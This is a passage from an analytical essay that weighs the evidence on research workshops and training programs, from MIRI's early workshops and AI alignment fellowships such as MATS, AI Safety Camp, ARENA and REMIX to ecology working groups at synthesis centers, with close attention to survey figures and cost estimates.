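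| | April 2012 | LaVictoire, a mathematician in Wisconsin, posts a related attempt and gets little response |
| | July 2012 | On a visit to California, he finds Yudkowsky, Stiennon and Paul Christiano, who encourage him |
| | August to September 2012 | Slepnev points out a fatal flaw; LaVictoire repairs it and starts a paper |
| | October 2012 | LaVictoire finds that his program fails his own test of optimality |
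| During | April 2013 | Participants define a wider class of programs, build a tool to test them and find PrudentBot |
| After | June 2013 | LaVictoire posts a draft |
| | September 2013 | At another workshop, Kenny Easwaran finds that one minor result is hard to prove, and LaVictoire later drops it |
| | December 2013 to January 2014 | Benya Fallenstein finds a gap and suggests repairs; LaVictoire uploads the final version |

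LaVictoire worked on the problem for at least 21 months, including three weeks at the workshop. Early in the workshop he gave the others a tutorial on his program, and they began to change it. This led them to modal agents, programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about their opponents. A branch of logic can be used to work out what two such programs will do without searching for the proofs. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote software to do this, and near the end Christiano found PrudentBot. LaVictoire says the group found nothing better than his earlier program until it had the software.

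The workshop seems to have helped because it made part of a conceptual problem well-posed. Nobody can check an answer to "What would a sensible cooperator do?", but once the group had settled on modal agents, a computer could test each new proposal, and people could try many in a day. LaVictoire had found his program's failure six months earlier and might have solved it alone eventually, but the workshop brought him two people who could write the software.

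MIRI planned to shrink the April workshop partway through, from twelve people for the first nine days to only the four from November 2012 for the last thirteen. If it kept to this plan, LaVictoire had already left when PrudentBot was found, and the person who found it was working in a group of four, closer to a SQuaRE than to a normal workshop. The plan comes to 160 person-days, or about 23 person-weeks, which participants divided among three projects.

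The workshop made progress on the part of the problem that it had made precise, but it didn't settle its original question of what it means for a program to be the best one. For any program, there may be opponents that punish it for behaving sensibly. One such opponent, which LaVictoire and his colleagues named TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. LaVictoire concluded that modal agents were probably too restricted for more advanced decision theories.

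### Twenty-seven events

MIRI chose this case because it was one of its clearest successes. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 events between November 2012 and July 2018, so readers can see how unusual the April workshop was. The table combines this list with MIRI's announcements of papers and reports.

| Period | Events | Length of each | Output that MIRI credits to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
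| November 2012 to May 2014 | 7 | 7 to 22 days | Papers or technical reports from 5 |
| 2015 | 6 | 3 days | Blog posts on projects from all 6 |
| 2016 to July 2018 | 14 | 1 to 3 days | None named |

The success rate is 5 out of 7 or 5 out of 27, depending on which events count as research workshops. Of the two early workshops not counted as successes, the one in November 2013 produced results that participants developed further in December. The one in September 2013 was on decision theory, and MIRI says only that participants were still writing up the results.

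The longer events have a much better record, but length may not be the reason. The 2015 workshops introduced newcomers to the research, and four of the 2016 events were part of a series of talks and workshops for a wider group of AI researchers. MIRI had also begun to hire people who could write papers between workshops, and its publication list includes at least four technical reports from 2015 by Nate Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, who all worked there by then.

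The number of reports also depends on when people write. Thirteen people attended the December 2013 workshop, and five of them wrote seven short reports, three by Fallenstein. Fallenstein explains in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the group set aside time to write during the workshop and in the days after it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski's report on the July 2013 workshop came out more than a year late. The seven reports from December therefore don't show that the workshop was seven times as productive as July's.

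Not all the ideas came from that week. According to MIRI, several of the reports built on the workshops in July and November and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between them. One of the two themes was how an AI system can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. If the system accepted that everything its successor proves is true, Löb's theorem would let it prove any statement, including false ones. The other theme was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved. Sawin and Demski's negative result from July belonged to this second theme. They showed that a rule that becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" can end up giving probability zero to true statements of a more complicated form. This was useful because people working on the problem could stop looking for a rule that did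 everything they wanted, but it didn't provide a solution.

MIRI's early workshops did better at keeping people together. Of the 35 people who attended the first seven, 15 came to more than one, and six who had jobs elsewhere later joined MIRI's staff. MIRI decided whom to invite back, so these numbers partly reflect its own choices. Still, this is better than at hackathons, where participants rarely return with the same team.

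### Logical induction

The second theme of the December workshop also led to MIRI's best-known mathematical result, logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016. It is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone knows whether they are true. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are good enough if no trader who calculates trades efficiently and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Many other properties follow from this condition. For example, if one statement implies another, in the long run the first never has a higher probability than the second.

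Garrabrant was thinking about the problem by June 2013, and that December he described a proposal to Demski, whom he knew from a Los Angeles discussion group. Demski turned out to be one of very few other people working on it. They started a regular group in April 2014. They later abandoned the proposal because, under it, learning that A implies B could make B seem much less likely.

Garrabrant then set a concrete test. Some numbers are far too large for anyone to compute their first digit, but a sensible method should give the digit 1 a probability of about 30%, because that is how often it comes first in sequences of this kind. His group failed to pass the test for about six months. In March 2015 he found a method that passed, but it was ugly, and he soon noticed that its probabilities might never converge. Demski's method produced probabilities that converged, but it failed the test. Garrabrant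 spent most of the next year looking for a method that did both.

He found the solution in February 2016 while walking to work, when he realized that any method lacking either property would let some gambler win without limit, so a method that no gambler could beat must have both. He told his colleagues at MIRI that day, and Jessica Taylor pointed out that if gamblers must change their bets smoothly as prices change, there is always a set of prices at which none of them can gain. The two had the main argument by the evening. Polishing the theory took six more months, although the first version already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

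Workshops played a small part in this. Garrabrant attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015, where the organizers reserved time for writing blog posts, and he began posting regularly. In July, at a MIRI summer program for new researchers, he defined a halfway goal that Fallenstein reached a few months later. It gave Garrabrant something to aim at, but the final idea came from the original two properties. Several workshops had worked on the same problem since 2013 without solving it, some with stronger mathematicians than a typical research group could bring together.

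Logical induction was also joint work. Garrabrant relied on Demski, the Los Angeles group and Taylor, and he had the key idea about two months after he started working full time at MIRI. It is hard to tell whether the full-time job or the colleagues in the office helped more. But a few people kept working on the problem for almost three years, and Garrabrant was one of them throughout. LaVictoire was similarly persistent with robust cooperation, as was Ray Solomonoff with his theory of prediction. These three successes suggest that a workshop is most useful to someone who already has a half-finished idea and will still be working on it a year later, though they don't show that one persistent person is enough.

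### MIRI's later judgment

In 2015, MIRI's *New paper* described its first technical results as promising. In 2016, MIRI added a second research agenda, on machine learning. *MIRI update and fundraising case* explains that this agenda was for a pessimistic scenario in which advanced AI arrived soon and worked much like the deep learning of the time. That is close to what happened, so the theory from the early workshops has had less influence on AI systems than MIRI hoped. Soares, by then the head of MIRI, made his complaint about the field's vague words in 2018, after all 27 events had taken place.

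In January 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of research because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough. That judgment was about how little time was left and doesn't imply that the workshops were a mistake.

Before that change of strategy, a small team at MIRI had tried sustained work in private. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a member recalls that the team withheld its research from other alignment researchers for fear that its way of thinking would help companies build more powerful AI. The team got stuck, and the member came to think it should have shared more. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out problems with its work. A week with a dozen critics might have found those problems much sooner.

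## What surveys say about AI alignment camps and research programs

MIRI's first seven workshops drew 35 people. AI alignment programs have since enrolled thousands, many of them new to the field, and several have surveyed their participants. The surveys cover ordinary participants as well as the successful ones that case histories tend to follow. But they rely mostly on self-reports, and in every case the program either wrote the evaluation or paid for it.

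| Program | Length | What participants do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apart Research hackathons | A weekend | Teams write a short research report |
| REMIX | A month or more, full time | Small groups study how a language model works |
| ARENA | Four to five weeks, full time | Take a technical course, then do a week-long project |
| AI Safety Camp | About three months, part time | Teams carry out a project |
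| MATS | 12 weeks, full time, often extended | Each fellow does research with a mentor |

Only the Apart weekends and REMIX come close to being research workshops.

People claim both that these programs recruit researchers and that they solve problems. A camp that turned ten physicists into alignment researchers would be worth paying for even if its own projects led nowhere, and so would one that solved an important problem but recruited no one. There is more evidence that the programs recruit researchers.

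### Counting new researchers at AI Safety Camp

In January 2024 the research firm Arb Research published an evaluation that AI Safety Camp's organizers had commissioned. The researchers surveyed people from every camp so far and got 24 replies, about 10% of all participants. People with strong feelings are most likely to answer such surveys, so the researchers also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

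Twenty-one of these 101 people had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had since published something other than their camp project. Arb then excluded everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment work, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate would be only 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

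The organizers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. If 5–10% of them became researchers, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate, which makes sense only if spending more converts a larger share of participants. At 1.6%, the cost would be $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, paid about $53,000 a year for someone to learn the necessary skills and about $80,000 a year for a working researcher.

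These costs leave out the participants' time. A camp project takes each member about 100 hours, so 100 participants put in about 10,000 hours, or five working years. At $60,000 a year, Arb's figure for a junior independent researcher's pay, that time is worth $300,000, as much as the largest budget the organizers proposed. The participants also got training and a finished project, so only part of that $300,000 should count as a recruitment cost.

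With only eight people out of 101, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A larger uncertainty is what those eight would have done without the camp, since Arb didn't compare them with rejected applicants or anyone else who didn't attend. Someone who publishes nothing before a camp and something after it may just have reached the age when people publish their first paper. Still, the eight included people who went on to do serious work, such as Fabien Roger, later at Redwood Research. Sam Holton, the lead evaluator, had expected nearly everyone to be on the way into the field already, and the clear exceptions surprised him.

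### The dispute over the camp's value

When the evaluation came out, the camp was running its ninth edition, with 130 people on 26 projects, and had no money for a tenth. Its organizers cited Arb's cost estimate in their appeal for funding, and researchers argued online about whether the camp deserved it.

One critic pointed out that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2022 or later, one in a journal the critic considered second-tier and the other at a conference workshop. The critic also objected to counting new researchers, arguing that a few people do most of the valuable research. Others doubted that a firm would publish harsh findings about a client, even if the client sincerely wanted to hear them.

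The organizers answered that they had asked for an honest assessment and that Arb had put Holton in charge because he had no connection with the camp. But Holton's co-author had attended early camps, and Arb co-founder Gavin Leech was among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Arb gives the number of these respondents as four in one place and five in another. With only 24 replies, one person's answer changes the result by about four percentage points.

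The defenders had the better argument about papers. The list went back to 2018 and had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. The organizers had never aimed at selective journals, and most alumni published later, on other projects. A camp where people try out research for 100 part-time hours each should not be expected to produce conference papers. But then papers can't count in the camp's favor either, so the case for it rests on its effect on participants' careers.

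The same critic compared a forum post by a camp team with one of the critic's own. The critic's post had taken nine person-weeks. The team's post had taken an estimated 24, and the critic thought it was slightly worse. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said the team had spent much of that time learning the subject. Even the lower figure suggests that a group of beginners needs more labor to get a result than one person who already knows the area.

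The most useful objection came from a grant evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund, who thought well of the fund's grants to the early camps but, after reading the plans for a later one, was excited about only a small fraction of the teams and recommended against funding it. The people Arb tracked attended before the camp began building teams around outside research leads with their own projects, so their careers are weak evidence of whether the new leads' projects were good. A funder would have learned more about that from reading the 26 project plans.

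Defenders also cited the alumni they worked with. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought that four of the six people on one of its teams had been to a camp. That share is high, but it leaves out the alumni who never entered the field.

### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. MATS wrote the report itself, thanked the program's donors and invited more donations.

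Of the 72 alumni who responded, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The response rate was 46%, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and about 85 didn't answer. If none of those 85 worked in alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. MATS has since put the share of all its alumni working in AI safety or security at 75–80%, so the people who didn't reply may have been much like those who did. But "safety or security" is a broader category, which includes people who went to work at the companies that build the most powerful AI systems.

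On research output, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, which 45% had written. MATS also asked what difference the program had made:

- 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it.
- 24% said it had sped up a publication by at least a month, and 10% by more than six months.
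- 8% said it had made the publication much better.

The first figure is hard to use because it combines people who thought their paper probably wouldn't exist with people who thought only that it might not. It also doesn't show what they would have written instead.

Among MATS alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. About 63% had met a research collaborator. One respondent, who called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome", said the people they met at MATS made it bearable. These benefits last longer than those of most hackathons, but MATS also had much longer to produce them (eight weeks in the summer of 2023). Meeting a collaborator doesn't mean they finished a project together, and 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators.

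MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, 106 of which it matched to application records from the fourth program onward. Of these, about 64% had published something and about a third had a paper at a top conference. Among those whose latest program was the fourth, the fifth or the fifth's extension, 17 of 20 had published, compared with 12 of 33 from the eighth and its extension, who had had less time. AIM's prizewinning papers show a similar lag, although machine learning papers come out much faster.

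MATS warns that the people who choose to answer the survey are the engaged and successful ones, and it rightly treats the results as an upper bound. For the winter 2023–24 program, mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. In 2025, ten people whose latest program was that one answered the survey, and seven of them had a top-conference paper. Since 63 scholars took part in the program, the replies show only that at least 11% of them had such a paper, which doesn't confirm the mentors' forecast.

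The employment figures from 2025 are too confusing to rely on. They put at least half of every cohort at a leading AI company and at least 83% at an AI safety organization, while MATS's commentary gives a lower range for the second group. The answers about how the program had helped are more informative:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
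| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

Alumni named skill more often than any other single benefit. MATS says in its commentary that they named it less often than networks and credentials, but that is true only if the résumé, connections and references are added together. Those three mostly help a person get a job ahead of somebody else, which matters for judging the program. If an employer has one position and a reference from a MATS mentor decides who gets it, the field gains a better match but no extra researcher.

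### How many would have come anyway

MATS asked the 63 scholars of winter 2023–24 what they would most likely have been doing without the program. About 24% said they would have done alignment research alone, and 13% with a mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So at least 37% expected to do alignment research anyway.

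If 100 people finish MATS and 78 go on to alignment work, as in the 2024 survey, the program's effect is 78 minus the number who would have done such work without it. In 2026 each fellow gets a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, which comes to $2.7 million for 100 fellows before housing, travel and staff.

| Would have done alignment work anyway | Added by MATS | Stipend and compute per added researcher |
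| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78 | $35,000 |
| 37 | 41 | $66,000 |
| 58 | 20 | $135,000 |
| 70 | 8 | $338,000 |

The first row shows the effect of MATS if the survey is taken at face value. The second shows the effect if only the 37% who expected to do alignment research would have stayed in the field without the program. The third also counts a third of the other 63% as people who would have stayed, assuming that people who apply to an alignment fellowship keep looking for a way in. The last counts just over half of them. Nobody knows which row is right. Some of the 37% might also have given up after months of working alone without pay, which would make the program's effect larger than the second row shows.

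These programs may bring people into the field earlier rather than bring in extra people. A founder of Timaeus, a research organization that grew out of MATS, said in the 2024 survey that something like its agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that the program probably sped it up by more than a year. That is a real gain, especially if time is short. But someone who enters the field a year early adds one year of research, so crediting the program with the whole career overstates its effect by a factor of ten or more.

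Adding up the programs' claims also counts some successes twice. One MATS respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and respondents to Arb's survey named Apollo among the projects they had pursued with people from AI Safety Camp. Apollo may have depended on both programs, but a funder who credits each with the whole organization counts it twice. Overlap among participants is common. In a set of 647 alumni of nine late-stage AI safety fellowships, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had done both MATS and the camp.

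MATS could now find out more about its effect on careers. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 program, and it made about 120 offers. In the largest track, applicants were scored numerically, and the top 600 or so went on to apply to particular mentors, who then ranked them. People just above and just below that cutoff were probably very similar, so comparing their careers a few years later would remove most of the selection effect. The comparison would be noisy, because at most about one in five people above the cutoff received an offer. Comparing the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on that mentor's waiting list would be less noisy, although a mentor's ranking may reflect something the records don't contain.

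### Learning faster at ARENA

ARENA trains people in the technical skills that alignment research needs. Its fifth program ran in London from 28 April to 30 May 2025, with 28 participants chosen from about 350 applicants. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, was optional. Participants then spent a week on each of three subjects and a final week on a project of their own.

ARENA's participants rated themselves out of ten before and after the program. Their average rating rose from 3.4 to 6.1 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, from 3.2 to 6.4 in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, and from 3.9 to 7.5 in testing language models. Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill because beginners don't know how much there is to learn, and people who have just enjoyed a course tend to score themselves generously. ARENA gave applicants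 a coding test before admitting them, and a similar test at the end would have been better evidence.

ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone, and the average answer was 9.3 weeks. The taught part lasted four weeks, so the program saved each person about five weeks, or roughly 150 person-weeks for the group. People can probably answer this question better than whether they would have changed careers, but their answers are still guesses made on the last day. The estimate also assumes that they would have finished studying on their own, which many people don't.

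ARENA had little room to recruit new people into AI safety. Eight of the 28 participants were already alignment researchers, and participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was right for them rose only from 7.9 out of ten before the program to 8.4 afterward. Eight participants left with confirmed offers of full-time work or study in the field, but ARENA reports that most of them already had those offers when they arrived.

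### Research results

By November 2025, Apart Research had held 45 weekend hackathons on AI safety, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports, or about one report for every ten participants. It also supports promising people after the weekend as fellows. Its 105 fellows had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and it counted 30 placements at other organizations. If each publication had grown out of a different hackathon report, 4.5% of the reports would have led to one. This is close to the 4–7% of ordinary hackathon projects that were still active after five or six months, though publishing a peer-reviewed paper is much harder than changing some code. Apart published these totals in an appeal for funds, and they don't include what the other participants did next.

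Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apart, expected more than 100 teams at the hackathon they planned on AI and biosecurity, held from 24 to 26 April 2026. They argue that a hackathon draws on a wider pool of people than a specialist conference and produces many independent approaches, which helps to show which problems are tractable. This argument doesn't depend on the average report being good, but it works best when somebody can check the answers. If 100 teams try to build a detector and three succeed, the organizers learn something about how hard the problem is and can see how the three did it. If the teams instead propose definitions of a safe AI system, the organizers still need a way to choose among them.

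MATS has the strongest publication record of these programs. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. That is about one paper for every three fellows, and the ratio is the same in its newer totals. MATS projects are too long to fit in a workshop, and many fellows stay on with a funded extension, so the record is partly evidence for the value of sustained work.

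The paper totals also leave out the work that mentors would otherwise have done. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors how they would have spent their time without the program. Of those mentors, 74% said that mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing, and 95% said that one more scholar would slow their own research. If a mentor who would have written one good paper alone instead helped three fellows write one each, the program added two papers, but this was a real gain only if the fellows' papers were about as good. No program has published a comparison of that kind. Arb decided not to judge the quality of the camp's research because it found the task too difficult.

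### What REMIX set out to do and what came of it

REMIX was the most direct attempt to solve problems with a large group. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, ran the month-long program in the winter of 2022–23. Participants worked on mechanistic interpretability, which examines the parts of a neural network to work out the algorithms it has learned. Redwood announced plans for 30 to 50 paid participants, who would spend a week learning its tools and then work in small groups, mostly on the model GPT-2 small. It hoped for many new explanations of how language models do particular tasks, ideas for better methods, and examples that would help automate the work. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practice running a large research collaboration.

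Redwood thought this kind of research had been hard to divide among many people because they didn't agree on what counted as evidence for an explanation. Its solution was causal scrubbing, a method that turns an explanation into tests. If an explanation implies that some activity inside the network doesn't matter for a task, the researcher can replace that activity with activity from another input and see whether the model still does the task. The method can reject an explanation but can't prove one. Causal scrubbing had roughly the same role as Lean in the Equational Theories Project, where strangers could contribute because a computer checked their work.

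At least two papers came partly out of the program. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". GPT-2 gives high probability to two-digit numbers above 17 and low probability to the rest. The paper found that certain components, called attention heads, carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and that later layers raise the probability of larger numbers. The ten most important neurons in one layer together approximate "greater than", though no single neuron makes the comparison. Each one raises or lowers the probability of a fixed set of years by an amount that depends on the start year.

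The researchers also tested whether the mechanism was general and found that it worked with little change for prices and number sequences. But it also switched on when the sentence gave the end of an event and the model had to predict its start, so the model predicted that things started after they ended. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the model was doing something between recalling memorized facts and real arithmetic.

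The second paper automated part of the method. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit REMIX, where they built an early prototype. Their algorithm treats the model as a network of connections and prunes it:

1. The researcher picks a task and prepares two sets of sentences, one that calls for the behavior and one that doesn't.
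2. The algorithm starts at the model's output and replaces the signal on one incoming connection with the signal from the second set.
3. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection for good.
4. It repeats this for every connection, working back toward the input.

On the greater-than task, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks, and its results depended heavily on the choice of the second set of sentences. Even so, it was one of the products Redwood had hoped for. The problem suited the program because researchers had already explained several tasks by hand, so anyone could check an automatic method against known answers.

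Neither paper was finished within the month. Redwood kept paying for the greater-than project's computing and travel after the program ended, and the first version of the paper came out in spring 2023. If REMIX filled its places, it took at least 30 person-months, and two papers are a modest output for that much work. Some participants' projects may have led to results that are harder to trace. Soon afterward, outside critics complained that many of the projects had failed for lack of experienced supervision, although the critics relied on private conversations.

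Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, had expressed doubts in the announcement. He thought the value of the research would probably cover the cost, but admitted it was unusual to make progress by having a large group work together. He also pointed out that researchers had picked these behaviors because they looked easy to explain. When Redwood studied how models choose between "is" and "was", it found a huge number of small effects, and he guessed this was more typical.

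In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that causal scrubbing, the shared test that let many people work in parallel, gave poor scores to existing explanations that they had believed were good. During a week's break in the program, Shlegeris questioned whether mechanistic interpretability was worth the effort and became much more pessimistic. Redwood moved on to other work during 2023, and he now thinks it should not have done interpretability research at all.

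That was probably the most important conclusion anyone at Redwood reached that winter. It concerned the open conceptual problem of what it means to understand a model and whether doing so would make AI safer. The participants had supplied some of the evidence, but Shlegeris reached the conclusion alone in the empty building. Greenblatt remembers that the two of them were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. A similar quiet week in October would have taken up almost none of Redwood's resources, and it might have led 30 to 50 people to work on a different question.

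## Scientific working groups compared with earlier work and with similar scientists

Most of the evidence on alignment programs comes from what their alumni report. Ecologists have better records of their meetings, because since the 1990s a few centers have brought groups together in much the same way and kept lists of the papers that followed. Researchers can therefore compare what participants published before and after joining a group, and compare that with what other scientists published.

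### How a working group operates

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS) opened in 1995 and became the model for later centers. *Science Incubators* (Rodrigo, Alberts and colleagues, 2013) lists three more that the US National Science Foundation had funded by 2013: NESCent for evolution, NIMBioS for mathematics and biology, and SESYNC for society and the environment. The centers specialize in synthesis, which means combining existing data, theories and methods to answer questions too broad for a single study.

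A scientist proposes a question and names the people to work on it, and a board of advisers chooses among the proposals. The center pays for the group's meetings over two or three years and provides staff support, but members don't receive a salary for the work. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) describes how a group looks at the data it has, decides which papers seem achievable and divides the tasks by skill. Members do their share at home and go through the task list together at the next meeting.

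*Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (Hackett, Leahey and colleagues, 2021) draws on several years of observing working group meetings. Younger scientists spoke to senior ones as equals, and groups switched quickly between proposing ideas and criticizing them, which the observers called "peer review on the fly".

A working group is thus a sprint that the same people repeat, with months of ordinary work in between. At each meeting, members have to tell the group what they have done since the last one. This is an advantage over a hackathon, where usually nobody is responsible for the next step.

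### Time together at NCEAS

Hampton and Parker (2011), in *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis*, combined ten years of research on how NCEAS groups behaved with a statistical analysis of their publications. Groups with more face-to-face interaction produced more peer-reviewed papers, as did groups that included a resident scientist based at the center. Collaborations across many universities usually publish less, but at NCEAS they published more. Participants also went on to collaborate more and became more visible in their field.

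The finding on face-to-face time is the most direct evidence that one short meeting is too little, but progress could also lead to more meetings. A group that is making progress has a reason to meet again, while one that has run out of ideas may skip its remaining meetings. Groups that met more would then have published more even if the extra meetings had added nothing. Any link between residents and publication could have a similar explanation, since residents can choose to join the groups that look most promising.

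A resident could well make a difference, though, by keeping an analysis going between meetings. The other members go home to teaching and other projects, while the resident stays where the group's data and technical help are and has synthesis as their main job that year.

### Forty-six scientists before and after

*Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014) compared scientists in working groups at NIMBioS, in Tennessee, with their own earlier work. Bishop (2013) gives the details in *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities*. The 46 faculty members came from six working groups that first met in 2009. The researchers counted their publications in 2007–08 and in 2010–11, and adjusted for factors such as field, tenure and year of PhD.

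| Measure, per person per year | Estimated change after joining | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | No significant change | 0.963 |
| Co-authors | +40% | 0.006 |
| Co-authors' institutions | +45% | 0.002 |
| Co-authors' countries | +21% | 0.042 |
| Fields published in | No significant change | 0.736 |

The total number of articles hardly changed, from 276 to 272. The six groups held their last meetings between November 2010 and September 2011, so the "after" period includes years in which they were still meeting, and most of their papers had probably not come out yet. The comparison therefore can't show that working groups lead people to write the same number of papers with more colleagues. It does suggest that taking part didn't noticeably reduce what people published in the meantime.

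The rise in co-authors has the opposite problem, because some of it would have happened anyway. *Whither ecological team science* (Gross, Bishop and Poppenwimer, 2020) found that papers in the journal *Ecology* had an average of 2.15 authors in 1999, 3.87 in 2009 and 4.65 in 2019. Subtracting one author from each paper leaves 1.15, 2.87 and 3.65 co-authors. Over the three years between the two NIMBioS periods, this trend alone would have added about 7% at the 2009–2019 growth rate, or about 32% at the 1999–2009 rate. These averages come from only 23 to 46 papers each, but they show that the true effect could be much smaller than 40%. A single paper signed by a whole group of 12 would also give each member up to 11 new co-authors, even if they never worked together again.

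Bishop said the next step was to add a comparison group. The sample also left out people who had dropped out of a group, and they probably gained the least.

The researchers interviewed six participants. The most successful ones described groups that split into smaller teams and had one clear leader who ran the daily routine. They also said they had worked with people they would not otherwise have met. The least successful case involved poor organization, the wrong mix of people, and leaders who didn't follow through on tasks. This fits the case histories of logical induction and robust cooperation, where one persistent person kept the work going, but six interviews are too few to establish the pattern.

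### Half the groups write most of the papers

NIMBioS supported over 50 working groups in about a decade, and they produced over 300 peer-reviewed papers, or about six per group. Gross and colleagues report that about half the groups wrote the vast majority of the papers. If the productive half wrote 90%, those groups averaged about 11 papers each and the others just over one.

A typical NIMBioS group has 11 people who meet three times for four days each, which comes to 132 person-days, or about 26 person-weeks. A week-long AIM workshop takes almost exactly as many person-weeks and averages 2.7 linked papers. The comparison is only weak evidence for several short meetings over one long one, because biologists publish more papers than mathematicians and a synthesis group often starts with data that other people have collected.

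Counts from different centers aren't easy to compare either. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* reports that 157 NCEAS groups had finished by 2007 and generated almost 2,000 publications, or about 13 per group. Hackett and colleagues found only 1,213 journal articles by scientists working at NCEAS from 1997 to 2013, which would be fewer than eight per group even if the 157 groups had produced them all. The larger figure presumably includes other kinds of publication.

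### Scientists who were already rising

A comparison with other scientists is only useful if they resemble the participants. In *The collaborative effect of scientific meetings*, people who had attended meetings of a research consortium on milk had 3,266 co-authorships with one another, while the same number of randomly chosen non-attendees had a median of 45. But researchers often go to a meeting because their collaborators go, so the difference is weak evidence of the meetings' effect.

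*Working groups, gender, and publication impact of Canada's ecology and evolution faculty* (2025) handles selection more carefully. It covers 1,244 university researchers who had held a grant from the same national committee, 183 of whom had published at least one paper from a working group. The analysis had two stages.

The first measured who gets in. It used the H-index, which rises as a researcher's papers gather citations. Each additional point went with a 7% higher rate of publishing a first working-group paper, so a researcher with ten more points did so at about twice the rate. Among people with the same H-index, each additional year since the PhD went with a rate 7% lower. Take two researchers with an H-index of 20, one of whom finished the PhD ten years ago and the other twenty. By these estimates, the younger one would join at about twice the rate of the older one. (The article's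 abstract describes the effect of academic age the other way round, but the estimates point to people who have risen fast.)

The second stage therefore followed only the 183 participants and compared each with their own past. A participant's H-index grew by an average of 1.44 points a year in the five years before the first working-group paper and 1.64 points a year in the five years after, an increase of 14%. Growth did not slow significantly later. The gain was similar for men and women.

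This method removes fixed differences between people and allows for a steady rise by projecting each person's earlier growth forward. It can't allow for growth that was already speeding up. Someone who has just won a large grant and hired three students will soon beat the projection whether or not they join a working group, and group leaders tend to invite such people. Citations have also increased throughout science, and without non-participants in this stage, we can't tell how much of the 14% other ecologists shared.

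The gain is also small. An extra 0.2 points a year comes to one point after five years, which a single well-cited paper can add. Papers from working groups received 4.4 times as many citations as other papers, so the group's own paper may account for much of the gain, even if nothing changed in the person's other work. The count also leaves out people whose group never published a paper.

A survey of the researchers provides some evidence of wider benefits. Nearly 80% of participants reported benefits besides publications. Most had begun collaborations that carried over into new projects, and about a quarter had reused a database that their group had built. However, only 169 researchers responded, 15% of those invited, and about 60% of the respondents had been in a working group.

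A better comparison would be between scientists who accepted an invitation to a working group and those who declined one. In the same survey, 63 of the 169 respondents had turned down at least one invitation, most often because of other work. Group leaders had invited both, so the leaders' choice couldn't explain a difference between them. The comparison would still be imperfect, because many people who declined one group had probably joined another, and someone too busy to attend may be busy because their career is going well.

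### Papers from the centers and papers from elsewhere

Hackett and colleagues wanted to know whether NCEAS and NESCent really combine different subjects, so they studied papers instead of people. They compared 1,526 articles from the two centers with about 397,000 from leading journals in related fields and general science. A program sorted the words in titles, abstracts and keywords into topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic.

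| Average per paper | Synthesis centers | Other papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
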